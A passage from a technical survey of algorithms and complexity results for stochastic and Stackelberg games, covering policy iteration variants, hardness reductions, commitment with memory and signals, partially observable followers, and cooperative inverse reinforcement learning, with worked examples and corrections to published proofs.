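Planners therefore stop when the answer is close enough. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) gives a test based on the residual of a guess, which is the largest change in any state's value when the operator is applied once more. If the residual is r and both players use the policies that solve the one-step games for that guess, neither can gain more than 2γr/(1 − γ) by switching to another policy. At V = 163/443 the residual is 0.00026, so neither player can gain more than 0.0046.

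### Policy iteration and how it fails

Value iteration slows down as γ approaches 1. In the worst case, each additional correct decimal digit takes 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 229 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. With simultaneous moves, each sweep also requires solving a linear program in every state.

In an MDP, policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds. It computes the exact value of the current policy by solving linear equations, switches to the best action in every state given those values, and repeats. No switch makes the policy worse, so the process can't cycle.

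Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp developed a two-player version of policy iteration in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*. For discounted games, each round starts from the leader's current policy and solves the follower's MDP, which gives the leader's best-response value V. It then solves the one-step game in each state, using V as the value of the next state, and the leader's part of the solutions becomes her new policy. Against any reply, the new policy's expected reward for one step plus the discounted V of the next state is at least the V of the current state. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the new policy's best-response value is at least V, so the policies never get worse from one round to the next. Each round takes more work than in one-player policy iteration, because it solves a whole MDP rather than only a set of linear equations.

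In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak suggested a shortcut that takes both players' strategies from the one-step games and evaluates that fixed pair with linear equations. In the game with value 0.36823, this gives 0.37037 after one round and is correct to six decimal places after two. It is fast because it is a form of Newton's method. But it no longer computes a best-response value, since the follower's policy is only his reply to the previous guess. The values can go down as well as up, and van der Wal showed in 1978 that the method can cycle forever among policies that aren't optimal.

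Filar and Tolwinski proposed a fix in 1991. Their method computes the same step but can shorten it, for example by halving it until the sum of squared residuals falls by enough. They claimed to prove that this always leads to the solution. Badger and colleagues refute the claim with a three-state game in which the leader has no choices. In state 1 she loses 0.71, and the follower then sends her either to state 2, where she loses 0.5 at every step, or to state 3, where she gains 0.5 at every step. The discount factor is 0.6, and the follower's best choice is state 2.

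At the starting point V = 0, however, states 2 and 3 look equally good to the follower, so the algorithm may pick state 3. Evaluating that choice gives values of −1.25 for state 2 and 1.25 for state 3. Any step towards these values makes state 2 the better reply for the follower, and the equation for state 1 no longer balances. The sum of squares is 1 at the start, 2.25 after a full step and 1.02 after a tenth of a step. It exceeds 1 for every positive step size, so the algorithm keeps shrinking the step forever. The longer version of Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) gives this calculation and a similar failure from the starting point that Filar and Tolwinski specified.

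The theorem shows that the algorithm evaluates only suboptimal policies and never stops, whereas the paper's introduction describes it as stopping at an arbitrarily bad policy. The unprotected method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak solves this game by taking the full step despite the larger error, then switching the follower to state 2 in the next round.

Badger and colleagues propose Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which keeps the fast step but checks its result. If the largest residual after the step is at most γ times its previous value, the algorithm accepts the result. Otherwise, it either improves the result with a limited number of value-iteration sweeps or discards it and applies one sweep to the old guess. The residual therefore falls in every round at least as fast as value iteration guarantees. In the three-state game, the algorithm can reject the first step and do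 a sweep instead. The sweep breaks the tie between states 2 and 3, and the next fast step gives the exact solution.

The tests used random zero-sum games and robust MDPs, in which the opponent, "nature", chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. The large games had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The table gives median running times in seconds. The RCPI row is for the version that discards bad steps without trying to improve them.

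| Method | Small games | Large games | Large inventory problems | Large gambler's-ruin problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253 | 23,630 | 106.6 |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.2 | 54.3 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 86.9 | 77.1 |
| RCPI | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.8 | 54.4 |

RCPI was about as fast as the methods without a guarantee, so the check adds almost no running time. The check is useful because Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method got stuck in a cycle on some of the inventory problems, which the medians don't show. The paper's summary says that RCPI beats other convergent methods by several orders of magnitude. Going by the medians, it was about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the large games and 270 times as fast on the inventory problems, but only twice as fast on the gambler's-ruin problems.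 In those problems, a gambler collects a reward only on reaching a target sum, and exact evaluation doesn't help until value iteration has carried that reward back to the earlier states.

### How hard fully observed games are

When the players' rewards are identical, the joint MDP has size polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, and linear programming solves it exactly.

With opposite rewards, the difficulty of computing the value depends largely on whether the players take turns. In a turn-based game, both players have optimal policies that are deterministic and stationary. Such a policy for the leader can prove that she can get at least K, because a checker can fix it and solve the follower's MDP in polynomial time. A policy for the follower can similarly prove that she can't. Deciding whether the leader can get at least K is therefore in NP, where yes answers have proofs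 that can be checked in polynomial time, and in coNP, where no answers do. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* (2019) credits Condon (1992) with placing turn-based games in both classes. Membership in both makes the problem unlikely to be NP-complete, since that would make NP and coNP equal.

If the discount factor is fixed, there is a fast algorithm too. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, study the turn-based form of Hoffman and Karp's method. They show that for n states and m actions in total it stops after at most a constant times

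(m / (1 − γ)) × log(n / (1 − γ))

rounds. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, however many digits the rewards have. The bound is the same as the one they prove for policy iteration in a one-player MDP, so by this measure the opponent adds no rounds.

The bound is less helpful when γ is part of the input and may be very close to 1. If γ is 0.99…9 with k nines, it takes k digits to write, but 1/(1 − γ) is 10ᵏ. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) therefore takes time exponential in the length of the input. In 2019 it was not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm handles this case.

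*Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, 2026) shows that a promising method for two-player games is not strongly polynomial. The method changes one action of the first player at a time, always the one with the largest apparent gain, and then recomputes the second player's best response. It is strongly polynomial for one-player MDPs with deterministic transitions, whatever the discount factor. With two players, Mei builds games in which every change creates a profitable loop for the first player and the best response immediately breaks it, so the policies step through the settings of a binary counter. A game with 4h + 2 states takes 2ʰ − 1 rounds. For h = 25, this means 102 states and more than 33 million rounds. The example requires 1 − γ to be about 10⁻²³, so it matters for the theory but hardly at all for a planner with γ = 0.99. Mei lists as open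 whether any strongly polynomial algorithm exists for these games.

There has also been progress in the other direction. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) tightens the analysis of a randomised method. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number of Random Positions* (2026) concerns games in which the payoff is the average reward per step and transitions are random in only a fixed number of states. It cites a work that, according to its title, gives a deterministic quasi-polynomial algorithm for all turn-based games with this payoff, meaning a running time of roughly n raised to a fixed power of log n. Such an algorithm would also cover discounted games, because if play restarts from the initial state with probability 1 − γ after each step, the average reward per step is (1 − γ) times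 the discounted value. However, the restarts make transitions random in every state, so the result for a fixed number of random states does not carry over in this way.

With simultaneous moves, an optimal policy may contain irrational probabilities, so the simple certificate for turn-based games can't be used. In 2024, Farina described exact computation as an open problem, even for two players with opposite rewards. Approximation is tractable as long as γ is bounded away from 1, because each sweep takes polynomial time and the number of sweeps grows only with the number of digits required.

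## Computing the value when the two players want different things

When the players' rewards are neither identical nor opposite, each state has a separate value for each player, and the leader again has to search over policies. Backward induction fails here because a late commitment by the leader also changes what the follower does earlier. The method picks the leader's best commitment for the last step, computes its value to each player, and uses those values to pick the commitment for the step before, without accounting for the effect on the follower's earlier actions.

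### A commitment that pays off earlier

The centipede game, which Rosenthal described in 1981, shows the problem. Two players take turns. Each can take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or continue and let the pot grow. Dibangoye and colleagues use a version with four moves, in which the leader moves first and third:

| Who takes | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
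| Follower at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Follower at move 4 | 2 | 4 |

Under backward induction, the follower takes at move 4 if the game gets that far. The leader therefore takes at move 3, because taking gives her 3 and continuing would give her 2. The follower would then get only 1 by continuing at move 2, so he takes and gets 2. That would leave the leader with 0, so she takes at move 1 and gets 1.

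If she instead commits to continuing at both of her moves, the follower expects 4 from continuing at move 2, so he continues and she gets 2. She gets 1 less by continuing at move 3 than by stopping there, but the game would not reach move 3 without her commitment to continue.

She can do better still by taking at move 3 with probability q. Continuing at move 2 is then worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q to the follower, which is at least 2 when q is at most 2/3. At q = 2/3 she gets 2.67.

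Checking her policy one move at a time does not lead her there. If she starts with the policy of taking at both moves, neither check gives her a reason to change it, even when the check uses the follower's correct long-run values.

### The theorem that failed

Vorobeychik and Singh had to correct the theorem that every discounted game of this kind has an optimal leader policy that is stationary. Vincent Conitzer gave them a counterexample with three states, which the game visits in a fixed order whatever the players do.

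In state 1, only the follower's action matters. L costs the leader M and earns him a small amount ε, while R gives both players 0. In state 2, only the leader's action matters. U costs the follower M, D costs him nothing, and she gets 0 either way. Nothing happens in state 3, where the game stays. (The corrected paper prints some of the state 2 payoffs with the label of state 1.)

Let M = 1000, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9. A stationary leader behaves the same way in state 2 whatever the follower did in state 1, so she cannot punish him for playing L. He plays L, and her value is −1000. Suppose instead that she commits to U if he played L and D if he played R. L is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 1000 = −899 to him and R is worth 0, so he plays R and her value is 0. Punishing L with any probability above 1/900 is enough. Her values under the two policies differ by M, so a stationary policy can be worse than the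 optimum by any amount.

According to the correction, the proof was wrong to use backward induction, as well as to assume that some leader policy is optimal from every state. In the counterexample, the leader gets 0 in state 2 whatever she does, and the threat benefits her only in state 1. A calculation that starts in state 2 therefore gives no basis for preferring one action to another.

The counterexample also depends on the leader seeing the follower's action. In the model of Dibangoye and colleagues she doesn't see it, and L and R lead to the same state, so she could not punish one action without also punishing the other.

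### How hard the search is

Letchford and colleagues classify the problem by how much the leader remembers and whether she can send signals. A leader who can send signals can draw her action in advance and send the follower a message that depends on the draw. Their results hold for any discount factor above 0.

| Leader's memory | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-hard | NP-hard |
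| A fixed number of steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Unlimited | NP-hard | Polynomial-time approximation |

The proof for stationary policies translates 3-SAT into a game. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals. A literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true.

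The game begins by moving to a random clause, where the leader picks one of the three literals. Suppose she picks x. If the follower cooperates, she gets a reward of 1/γ, he gets nothing yet, and the game moves to a state for the variable x. If he defects, he gets 1, she gets nothing, and the game ends. Only the leader acts in the variable's state. Playing "true" there gives him 1/γ, which is worth 1 to him one step earlier, and playing "false" gives him nothing. If she always plays "true", cooperating and defecting are equally good for him, and he breaks the tie in her favour by cooperating. If she plays "true" any less often, he defects.

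For a literal ¬x, the follower can end the game at once, which pays her 1/γ and him nothing, or go on to the variable's state, which pays her nothing. He ends the game only if she always plays "false" there. (The published proof names the wrong reply at this point, but the payoffs work as described here.)

The leader's total reaches 1 only if she collects 1/γ in every clause, which requires her choices in the variable states to make every clause true. An algorithm that finds the best stationary policy would therefore also solve 3-SAT. Signals do not help her, because she still has to play the same action every time she is in a given variable's state.

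If the leader remembers h steps, inserting h idle steps before each variable's state makes her forget which clause she came from. This doesn't work if her memory is unlimited, because she could play "true" in the state for x after a clause containing x and "false" after a clause containing ¬x. She would then collect the reward from every clause even if the formula were unsatisfiable.

For unlimited memory, Letchford and colleagues use the KNAPSACK problem instead. There are N items with values pᵢ and weights wᵢ, and the aim is to choose the most valuable set whose total weight is at most W. The follower first chooses between losing W immediately, which ends the game, and moving to a random item. At item i he can accept a loss, which pays the leader, or decline. If he declines, the leader chooses whether to impose the same loss anyway, which pays her nothing. The payoffs are scaled so that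 an accepted item adds pᵢ to her expected total and subtracts wᵢ from his.

If she commits to imposing the loss at item i, he accepts because he gains nothing by declining; otherwise he declines. He agrees to enter only if the items she enforces weigh at most W in total. With values 6, 5 and 4, weights 5, 4 and 3, and W = 7, she should enforce the second and third items, for a total value of 9. Memory cannot help her, because only one history leads to each of her decisions.

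A standard algorithm solves KNAPSACK in time proportional to N × W, so this proof shows NP-hardness only for games whose payoffs can be very large numbers.

Dibangoye and colleagues prove hardness for deterministic stationary policies with a game in which the follower makes only one decision. The leader walks around a graph with n vertices and earns 1 each time she leaves her starting vertex. If she returns every k steps, her total is V = 1/(1 − γᵏ), which is larger for shorter loops. Let v be the total for k = n. Before she sets out, the follower can refuse, which gives him 0 and her v − 1, or accept, which gives him v − V and her V. He accepts only if her loop has at least n steps, and her total reaches v only if the loop has at most n steps, so she needs a loop of exactly n steps to earn v. Without memory or randomness she cannot visit a vertex twice within a loop, so this loop must visit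 every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has such a loop is NP-complete.

### Searching for the best stationary policy

Despite their correction, Vorobeychik and Singh still compute stationary policies, since a policy that depends on the whole history may have no finite description. They write the search as one optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the leader's probabilities, both players' values in each state, and an on-off variable φ(s, a₂) that equals 1 if the follower picks a₂ in state s. Let Q₂(s, a₂) be what a₂ is worth to him given her policy, and let Z be a large constant. For every state and action, the program requires

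0 ≤ V₂(s) − Q₂(s, a₂) ≤ (1 − φ(s, a₂)) × Z

The left inequality makes V₂(s) at least as large as the worth of every action. For the action the follower picks, the right-hand side is 0, so V₂(s) equals that action's worth and the action must be a best response. For other actions, the right-hand side is so large that it has no effect. A similar constraint computes the leader's value from the same follower action, and the program maximises that value averaged over the starting states.

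The problem is difficult because Q₂ multiplies the leader's probabilities by the follower's values, and both are unknown. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore restrict the leader to a few probability levels, with an on-off variable for each. Linear inequalities can then express the products, which gives a mixed-integer linear program.

They compared the two versions on 100 random games with two actions per player. With six states, the original program took 1,964 seconds on average and found policies worth 9.64. The linear version, which approximates the original using five probability levels, took 25 seconds and found policies worth 11.26. Its policies were better because the solver for the original program often stopped at a poor solution, and in a fifth of the games it found none. Going from five states to six made both versions about five times slower.

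The paper also bounds the leader's loss from using only a few probability levels, but the bound does not hold in general because its proof assumes that she can round her probabilities without changing the follower's reply. Suppose he gives the reply she wants only when she plays her first action with probability between 0.45 and 0.47, and she earns 1 for that reply and 0 for any other. With the levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 she always gets 0, while the bound guarantees 0.75. More levels would fix this case, but even a very fine grid can miss the reply if the follower gives it only at a single probability, where it ties with another reply.

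The same paper plans routes for a patrol boat guarding five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor against an attacker who can see where it is. When the attacker is more risk-averse, the best policy spreads the patrol over more targets. This effect fades as the players become more patient, because a patient attacker waits until the boat is out of reach.

### Iterating on values or policies

Value iteration would be simpler than a mixed-integer program. In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) examine when it works. They adapt Shapley's method to games with two sets of rewards. Their method keeps an estimate of both players' values and, in each state, solves a one-step game in which the leader commits to a mixture of actions and the follower replies. Each of these games is easy to solve. For every follower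 action, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response, and the leader then chooses the best of these mixtures.

Bucarey and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal stationary policy if the follower is myopic, meaning that he cares only about his immediate reward, or if his actions do not affect the next state. In both cases his best reply depends only on immediate rewards, so the leader can predict it correctly even if the guess of his future value is wrong. They also prove that his reply is independent of that guess only in these two cases. This is consistent with the hardness proofs above, in which the follower cares about the future and his actions affect the next state.

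Conitzer's counterexample falls in the second case, because neither player's actions affect the next state. The method would correctly return −1000 as the best value for a stationary policy, although a leader with memory gets 0.

In other games the method may not converge, or may converge to a suboptimal result. Kudo and Akimoto explain that when it does converge, the leader's policy is optimal against a follower whose expectations about the future stay fixed when her policy changes. In the centipede game, such a follower expects 1 after move 2 even if the leader switches to continuing at move 3, so switching seems to gain her nothing and she stays at 1.

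Bucarey and colleagues also question the mixed-integer approach because its answer sometimes depends on how the starting states are weighted and is sometimes not optimal from every starting state. This is not a defect for a planner who knows where the game starts, since the optimum itself depends on the starting state.

Kudo and Akimoto propose a form of policy iteration that recomputes the follower's true best response to every candidate policy. A candidate passes their test if, in every state, following it for one step and then receiving the current policy's value is worth at least as much to the leader as following the current policy throughout. They prove that a candidate that passes is at least as good as the current policy in every state, so the leader's values never fall. Finding such a candidate can be slow because the algorithm cannot choose the leader's actions one state at a time,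 since a change in one state can alter the follower's replies in others.

The algorithm always converges, but its result may depend on the initial policy. In the centipede game without discounting, the result depends on q, the probability that the initial policy takes at move 3. If q is at most 2/3, the algorithm can raise it to 2/3, and the leader gets 2.67. If q is higher, the follower takes at move 2. Lowering q would then reduce the leader's value at move 3, so the test rejects the change, and the leader ends up taking at move 1 for a value of 1.

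That last policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better in some state without being worse in another. Kudo and Akimoto aim for Pareto optimality because a policy that is best in every state may not exist, and they prove that the algorithm achieves it when the leader is myopic. But this policy's only advantage is its value at move 3, which is of little use to a leader who starts at move 1.

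### Signals

Unlimited memory with signals is the only combination in the complexity table that is not NP-hard. Signals can help the leader a lot in a longer game, but not in a one-step game, where she can do just as well by committing to the best of the mixtures she would play after each signal. The example here follows Letchford and colleagues, with specific numbers and no discounting.

The follower first chooses between taking 1, which ends the game and gives the leader nothing, and going on to a second state with these payoffs (the leader's first):

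| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The leader earns something only if the players reach U and L. Without signals, the follower plays L only if she plays U at least 95 percent of the time. He then expects at most 0.1 from the second state, so he takes the payoff of 1 instead. If she plays U less often, he plays R. Her value is 0 in either case.

With signals, she can toss a fair coin to choose between U and D and tell him the result once he has reached the second state. He answers U with L and D with R, so he expects 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05. This is more than the 1 he could take at the start, so he goes on, and she gets 1 on average. If she announced the result before his first choice, he would take the 1 whenever the coin chose U.

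To compute such policies, Letchford and colleagues adapt QPACE, an algorithm for games in which a trusted device sends recommendations to both players. Instead of a single value, each state has a set of achievable payoff pairs, one payoff for each player. The algorithm starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes pairs that would require a player to follow a recommendation against their own interest. The adapted version checks only the follower's interest, because the leader has committed.

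A pair of promised payoffs summarises all the players need to know about the past, so the algorithm doesn't have to list histories. It finds an approximate solution within a chosen tolerance in polynomial time, and in tests on random games its running time grew linearly with the number of states. The tolerance applies to the follower's incentives, so some of the pairs the algorithm keeps rely on him giving up a small amount of payoff, and the leader's value can fall sharply if he refuses.

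In the same tests, the benefit of commitment over letting her choose which equilibrium to play shrank as the discount factor rose. When the future counts for more, players can enforce agreements by threatening later punishment, so they need commitment less.

### Planning over credible sets

Dibangoye and colleagues restore a Bellman equation without signals by changing what counts as a state. An occupancy state is a probability distribution over the current state and both players' histories. Once the leader has fixed her decision rules for the first few steps, each way the follower might have played produces one occupancy state. The set of all of them is called a credible set. Her next decision rule δ turns a credible set c into another one, T(c, δ), with no randomness involved, so

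Vₜ(c) = max over δ of Vₜ₊₁(T(c, δ))

The planner uses rewards only at the end. Each occupancy state in the final set has a total reward for each player. The planner picks the state with the highest total for the follower, breaking ties in the leader's favour, and returns the leader's total.

In the centipede game, if the leader commits to continuing and then taking, the follower can choose between (0, 2) and (3, 1), and he picks (0, 2). If she commits to continuing twice, his options include (0, 2) and (2, 4), and he picks (2, 4). The method fixes his choice at move 2 only after her whole policy is known, which backward induction failed to do.

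The new state space is far larger than the old one. There are infinitely many credible sets, because the leader can randomise, and each can contain a huge number of occupancy states. The method discards an occupancy state if another gives the same probabilities for the current state and is at least as good for both players and better for one. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that this is safe when the leader uses a Markov policy, but they also apply it to policies with memory. Their algorithm works with a sample of credible sets and solves a mixed-integer program to improve the policy at each.

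They also state, incorrectly, that the leader's value changes continuously between similar credible sets. In a single step of the door example, the follower goes if the door is open with probability 0.3 or more, and otherwise waits. At 0.3 the leader's value jumps from −0.6 to 0.9, although the credible sets just below and just above are almost identical. The error bound they give for the sampling is therefore in doubt, but the Bellman equation does not depend on that bound.

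The experiments used five small games and limited each run to ten minutes. The table shows the leader's value, with running times in seconds in brackets. "Myopic" means that the planner assumes a myopic follower.

| Game and number of steps | Myopic | Backward induction | Credible sets, Markov | Credible sets, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENTIPEDE, 6 | 1 (0.13) | 1 (0.17) | 4.67 (0.11) | 4.67 (3.68) |
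| MATCH, 3 | −1000 (0.02) | −1000 (0.04) | −1000 (0.01) | 0 (0.01) |
| MATCH, 6 | −2000 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) | 0 (0.03) |
| DEC-TIGER, 6 | 120 (0.10) | 120 (0.20) | 120 (0.30) | 120 (0.45) |
| MABC, 6 | 5.93 (0.08) | 5.93 (0.09) | 5.93 (0.59) | 5.93 (208.6) |
| PATROLLING, 6 | 0 (0.26) | 0 (0.14) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (66.23) |

Two further baselines searched the full set of policies, one with a linear program for each follower policy and the other with a single mixed-integer program. Neither finished on any three-step game. With three steps, each player in MATCH already has 2⁷³ deterministic policies.

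MATCH is a repeating version of Conitzer's counterexample, with extra states that reveal the follower's action to the leader. When the game lasts one or two steps, even a leader with memory gets −1000, apparently because the game ends before she can punish the follower. With three or more steps, she gets 0. The longest run covered 15 steps and took 64 seconds.

The last three games in the table have identical or opposite rewards, so ordinary dynamic programming solves them much faster. CENTIPEDE shows the benefit of planning over credible sets but no benefit from memory. In longer runs, the version with memory gives values of 7 for eight steps and 9 for ten, while the Markov version gives 6.67 and 8.67. But players can reach each state of this game in only one way, so memory cannot help. If the payoffs keep growing in the same pattern, 6.67 and 8.67 are the true optima and the higher numbers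 are approximation errors. The evidence that memory helps in practice therefore comes from one game, which its designers built to show that benefit.

### Opposite rewards with different discount factors

Two players can want different things even when every reward to one is a loss to the other. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies turn-based games of this kind in which the leader is more patient than the follower.

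In one example, the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.1. The follower can stay where he is and get nothing, or move to a state where the leader acts. There she can pay him 1 and send him back, or make him pay her 1 at every step forever. If she always made him pay, he would stay where he is. She instead commits to sending him back with probability 10/19. He hardly cares about payments after the first, so the chance of receiving 1 makes up for the risk of having to pay forever, and moving is as good for him as staying. Her value is 6.61. If he had to commit first, he would stay and she would get 0. With equal discount factors, the order of commitment would not matter.

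The leader may also need memory. In a second example, her discount factor is 0.9 and his is 2/3. A coin toss sends the game to her state or to his. In his state, he can end the game or collect 1 from her and pass the game to her state. In her state, she can end the game or make him pay her 1 at every step forever. If the game came directly to her state, she should always make him pay. If it came through his, she should do so with probability 3/4, because a higher probability would lead him to end the game in his state. This policy is worth 6.33 to her. A stationary leader has to use the same probability in both cases and gets at most 5.32.

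Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-complete in these games, and that the problem remains NP-hard if policies may also depend on the time step. In their abstract they also claim hardness for general policies, but their theorem covers only those two kinds.

The problem becomes much easier if the players can sign a contract. The leader proposes a policy for each player and a payment to the follower, who accepts or rejects the package before the first move. In the first example, she can pay him 1/9 to move and then start the stream at once, which is worth 8.89 to her. He cannot change his mind after accepting, so his policy no longer has to be a best response to hers, and the result is not a best-response value.

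To find the best contract, the algorithm first computes what the follower could guarantee himself by rejecting it, which is the value of an ordinary zero-sum game with his discount factor. If he accepts, a single planner controls both players. Distant rewards matter far more to the leader than to him, so after some number of steps κ both players do what is best for her. The algorithm plans the earlier steps with a linear program. Unless the two discount factors are almost equal, the computation is no harder than solving an ordinary turn-based game.

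With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1, κ was at most 2 in all the benchmarks, and the algorithm solved a game with 209,307 states in 516 seconds. With discount factors of 0.55 and 0.50, κ was between 17 and 35 in the two grid games, and two of the six runs on those games exceeded the ten-minute limit.

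## Computing the value when only one player has hidden information

How much harder planning becomes when only one player sees the state depends on whether that player leads or follows. If the follower cannot see the state, finding his best reply is hard even after the leader has fixed her policy. The leader can predict a follower who sees everything much more easily, because she can work out his best reply separately for each state.

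### A follower who cannot see the state

Once the leader's policy is fixed, the follower can average over her actions to get his own rewards and transition probabilities, as he did when he saw the state. He now faces a POMDP instead of an MDP, so he has to act on a belief about the state. Updating that belief depends on her policy, because any action of hers that he observes is evidence of what she knows.

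Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, work this out for a very small poker game. A dealer and a gambler each put one coin in the pot and get one card from a deck numbered 1 to 8. The gambler can bet a second coin or pass, and if he passes, the dealer can bet. A player who faces a bet either calls it with a second coin or folds and loses the first. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Both cards are private, but once the dealer's policy is fixed, her card is part of the state that the gambler cannot see.

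Suppose the gambler holds a 5 and passes, and the dealer bets. After he passes, her policy is to bet with a 7 or an 8, bluff with probability q if she has the 1, and otherwise pass. Folding costs him 1 coin. Calling wins 2 coins against the 1 and loses 2 against the 7 or 8. If q = 1, the three cards are equally likely and calling loses two-thirds of a coin on average, which is less than folding loses, so he should call. If q = 0.5, the probability that she has the 1 is only 0.2 and calling loses 1.2 coins on average, so he should fold. He is indifferent at q = 2/3.

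A POMDP usually has infinitely many possible beliefs, but the gambler only has to decide in 16 situations, because he can hold any of eight cards and acts either at the start or after he passes and the dealer bets. Each situation produces one belief, so he can treat the beliefs as the states of a small MDP and solve it exactly. Oliehoek and colleagues first computed equilibrium policies for both players, which give the dealer an average of 0.0625 coins per game. They then computed each player's best response to the other's equilibrium policy and got the same payoff, as theory predicts. Such a best response is optimal against that particular opponent, but another opponent may be able to exploit it.

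### How hard the follower's problem is

Most POMDPs cannot be reduced to only 16 beliefs. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that solving a POMDP over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete, and that the problem is NP-complete if the player gets no observations.

Planning without observations is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Suppose one clause of a 3-SAT formula is chosen at random and hidden from the player, who sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 at the end if that clause is true. Because he doesn't know which clause it is, he can be sure of earning 1 only if his choices make every clause true. If a coin toss that he can see sets every second variable instead, he must be able to make every clause true however the coin lands. Deciding whether he can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

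The leader plays no part in this example, so evaluating even a single leader policy can be PSPACE-hard when the follower can't see the state. When he can see it, evaluating a stationary policy is easy and only the search over the leader's policies is hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, even after unlimited precomputation, a player who can't see the state most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial memory and polynomial time for each decision.

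*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable for both discounted and undiscounted rewards. The proof adapts a result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and move between states at random. No algorithm can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a given threshold. This result applies to planning because a plan for a player who gets no observations is also a string, with actions as its letters.

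With discounting, undecidability is a limited obstacle because a program can approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy by cutting off the process after enough steps. It can refine this estimate until it determines whether the value is above or below the target, and it runs forever only if the value exactly equals the target. Without discounting, a planner can't ignore distant rewards, and Madani and colleagues show that the corresponding approximation problems are undecidable too.

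### A human who knows the goal and a robot that does not

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that depends on a parameter θ, such as the dish the human wants to cook. Only the human knows θ, but both players see everything else, including each other's actions. The robot has to infer θ from what the human does, and the human can choose actions that make this easier.

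Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, plan for the robot and let the human respond. The robot is therefore the leader, and the human, who has full information, is the follower. Because they share a reward, the argument for the joint MDP also applies here, and the robot's optimal best-response value equals the value of the best pair of policies.

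In principle, a POMDP solver can find that pair. The single decision-maker in this POMDP is a planner who knows only what both players know. Because the right action for the human depends on θ, the planner gives him a decision rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". Each state of the POMDP combines the visible state x with θ, and each action combines a rule for the human with an action for the robot. The observation is the human's action. If he adds tomatoes under the example rule, the planner concludes that he wants soup.

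The difficulty is the number of rules. A rule picks one human action for each value of θ, so five actions and four values give 5⁴ = 625 rules. If the robot also has five actions, the POMDP has 625 × 5 = 3,125 actions. With ten values of θ, it would have almost 49 million.

### Putting the human's reply inside the Bellman update

Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules. Their method builds up conditional plans for the robot, starting from the last step. A plan σ consists of an action a_R to take now and a later plan v(a_H) for each action a_H that the human might take. For each later plan, the algorithm has already stored its value α for every combination of x and θ. If the robot follows σ, the human's action a_H therefore leads to an expected future value of

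Q(x, θ, a_H) = Σ over x′ of T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) × α(x′, θ; v(a_H))

The robot's belief doesn't appear in this formula, because σ already specifies the robot's response to everything the human might do. The human knows θ, so he can just pick the action with the largest Q. The value of the whole plan is then

α(x, θ; σ) = R(x, θ) + γ max over a_H of Q(x, θ, a_H)

This is the modified Bellman update. It is optimal because choosing the best rule amounts to making a separate choice for each θ. If b(θ) is the robot's belief and δ(θ) is the action that rule δ assigns to θ, then

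max over δ of Σ over θ of b(θ) × Q(x, θ, δ(θ)) = Σ over θ of b(θ) × max over a_H of Q(x, θ, a_H)

With five actions and four parameter values, the left side requires comparing 625 rules, while the right side needs only 20 values of Q. The maximising actions are also the same for every belief, so the algorithm can choose them before the robot's belief is available.

The reduction in plans grows with each step. Before any pruning, a POMDP with A actions and O observations turns k plans into A × kᴼ plans at the next step. Suppose the human and the robot have three actions each and θ has two possible values. The standard method has 27 actions, so it generates 27 plans for one step and 531,441 for two. The modified method generates 3 plans for one step, 81 for two and about 1.6 million for three. The number of robot plans still grows quickly, and both methods have to discard plans that are not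 the best for any belief.

Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game. At each step, the human and the robot each add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they make exactly the dish the human wants. The table gives the time in seconds to find an optimal robot policy with two ingredients, and so three actions per player.

| Possible recipes | Actions in the standard POMDP | Standard update | Modified update |
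|---|---|---|---|
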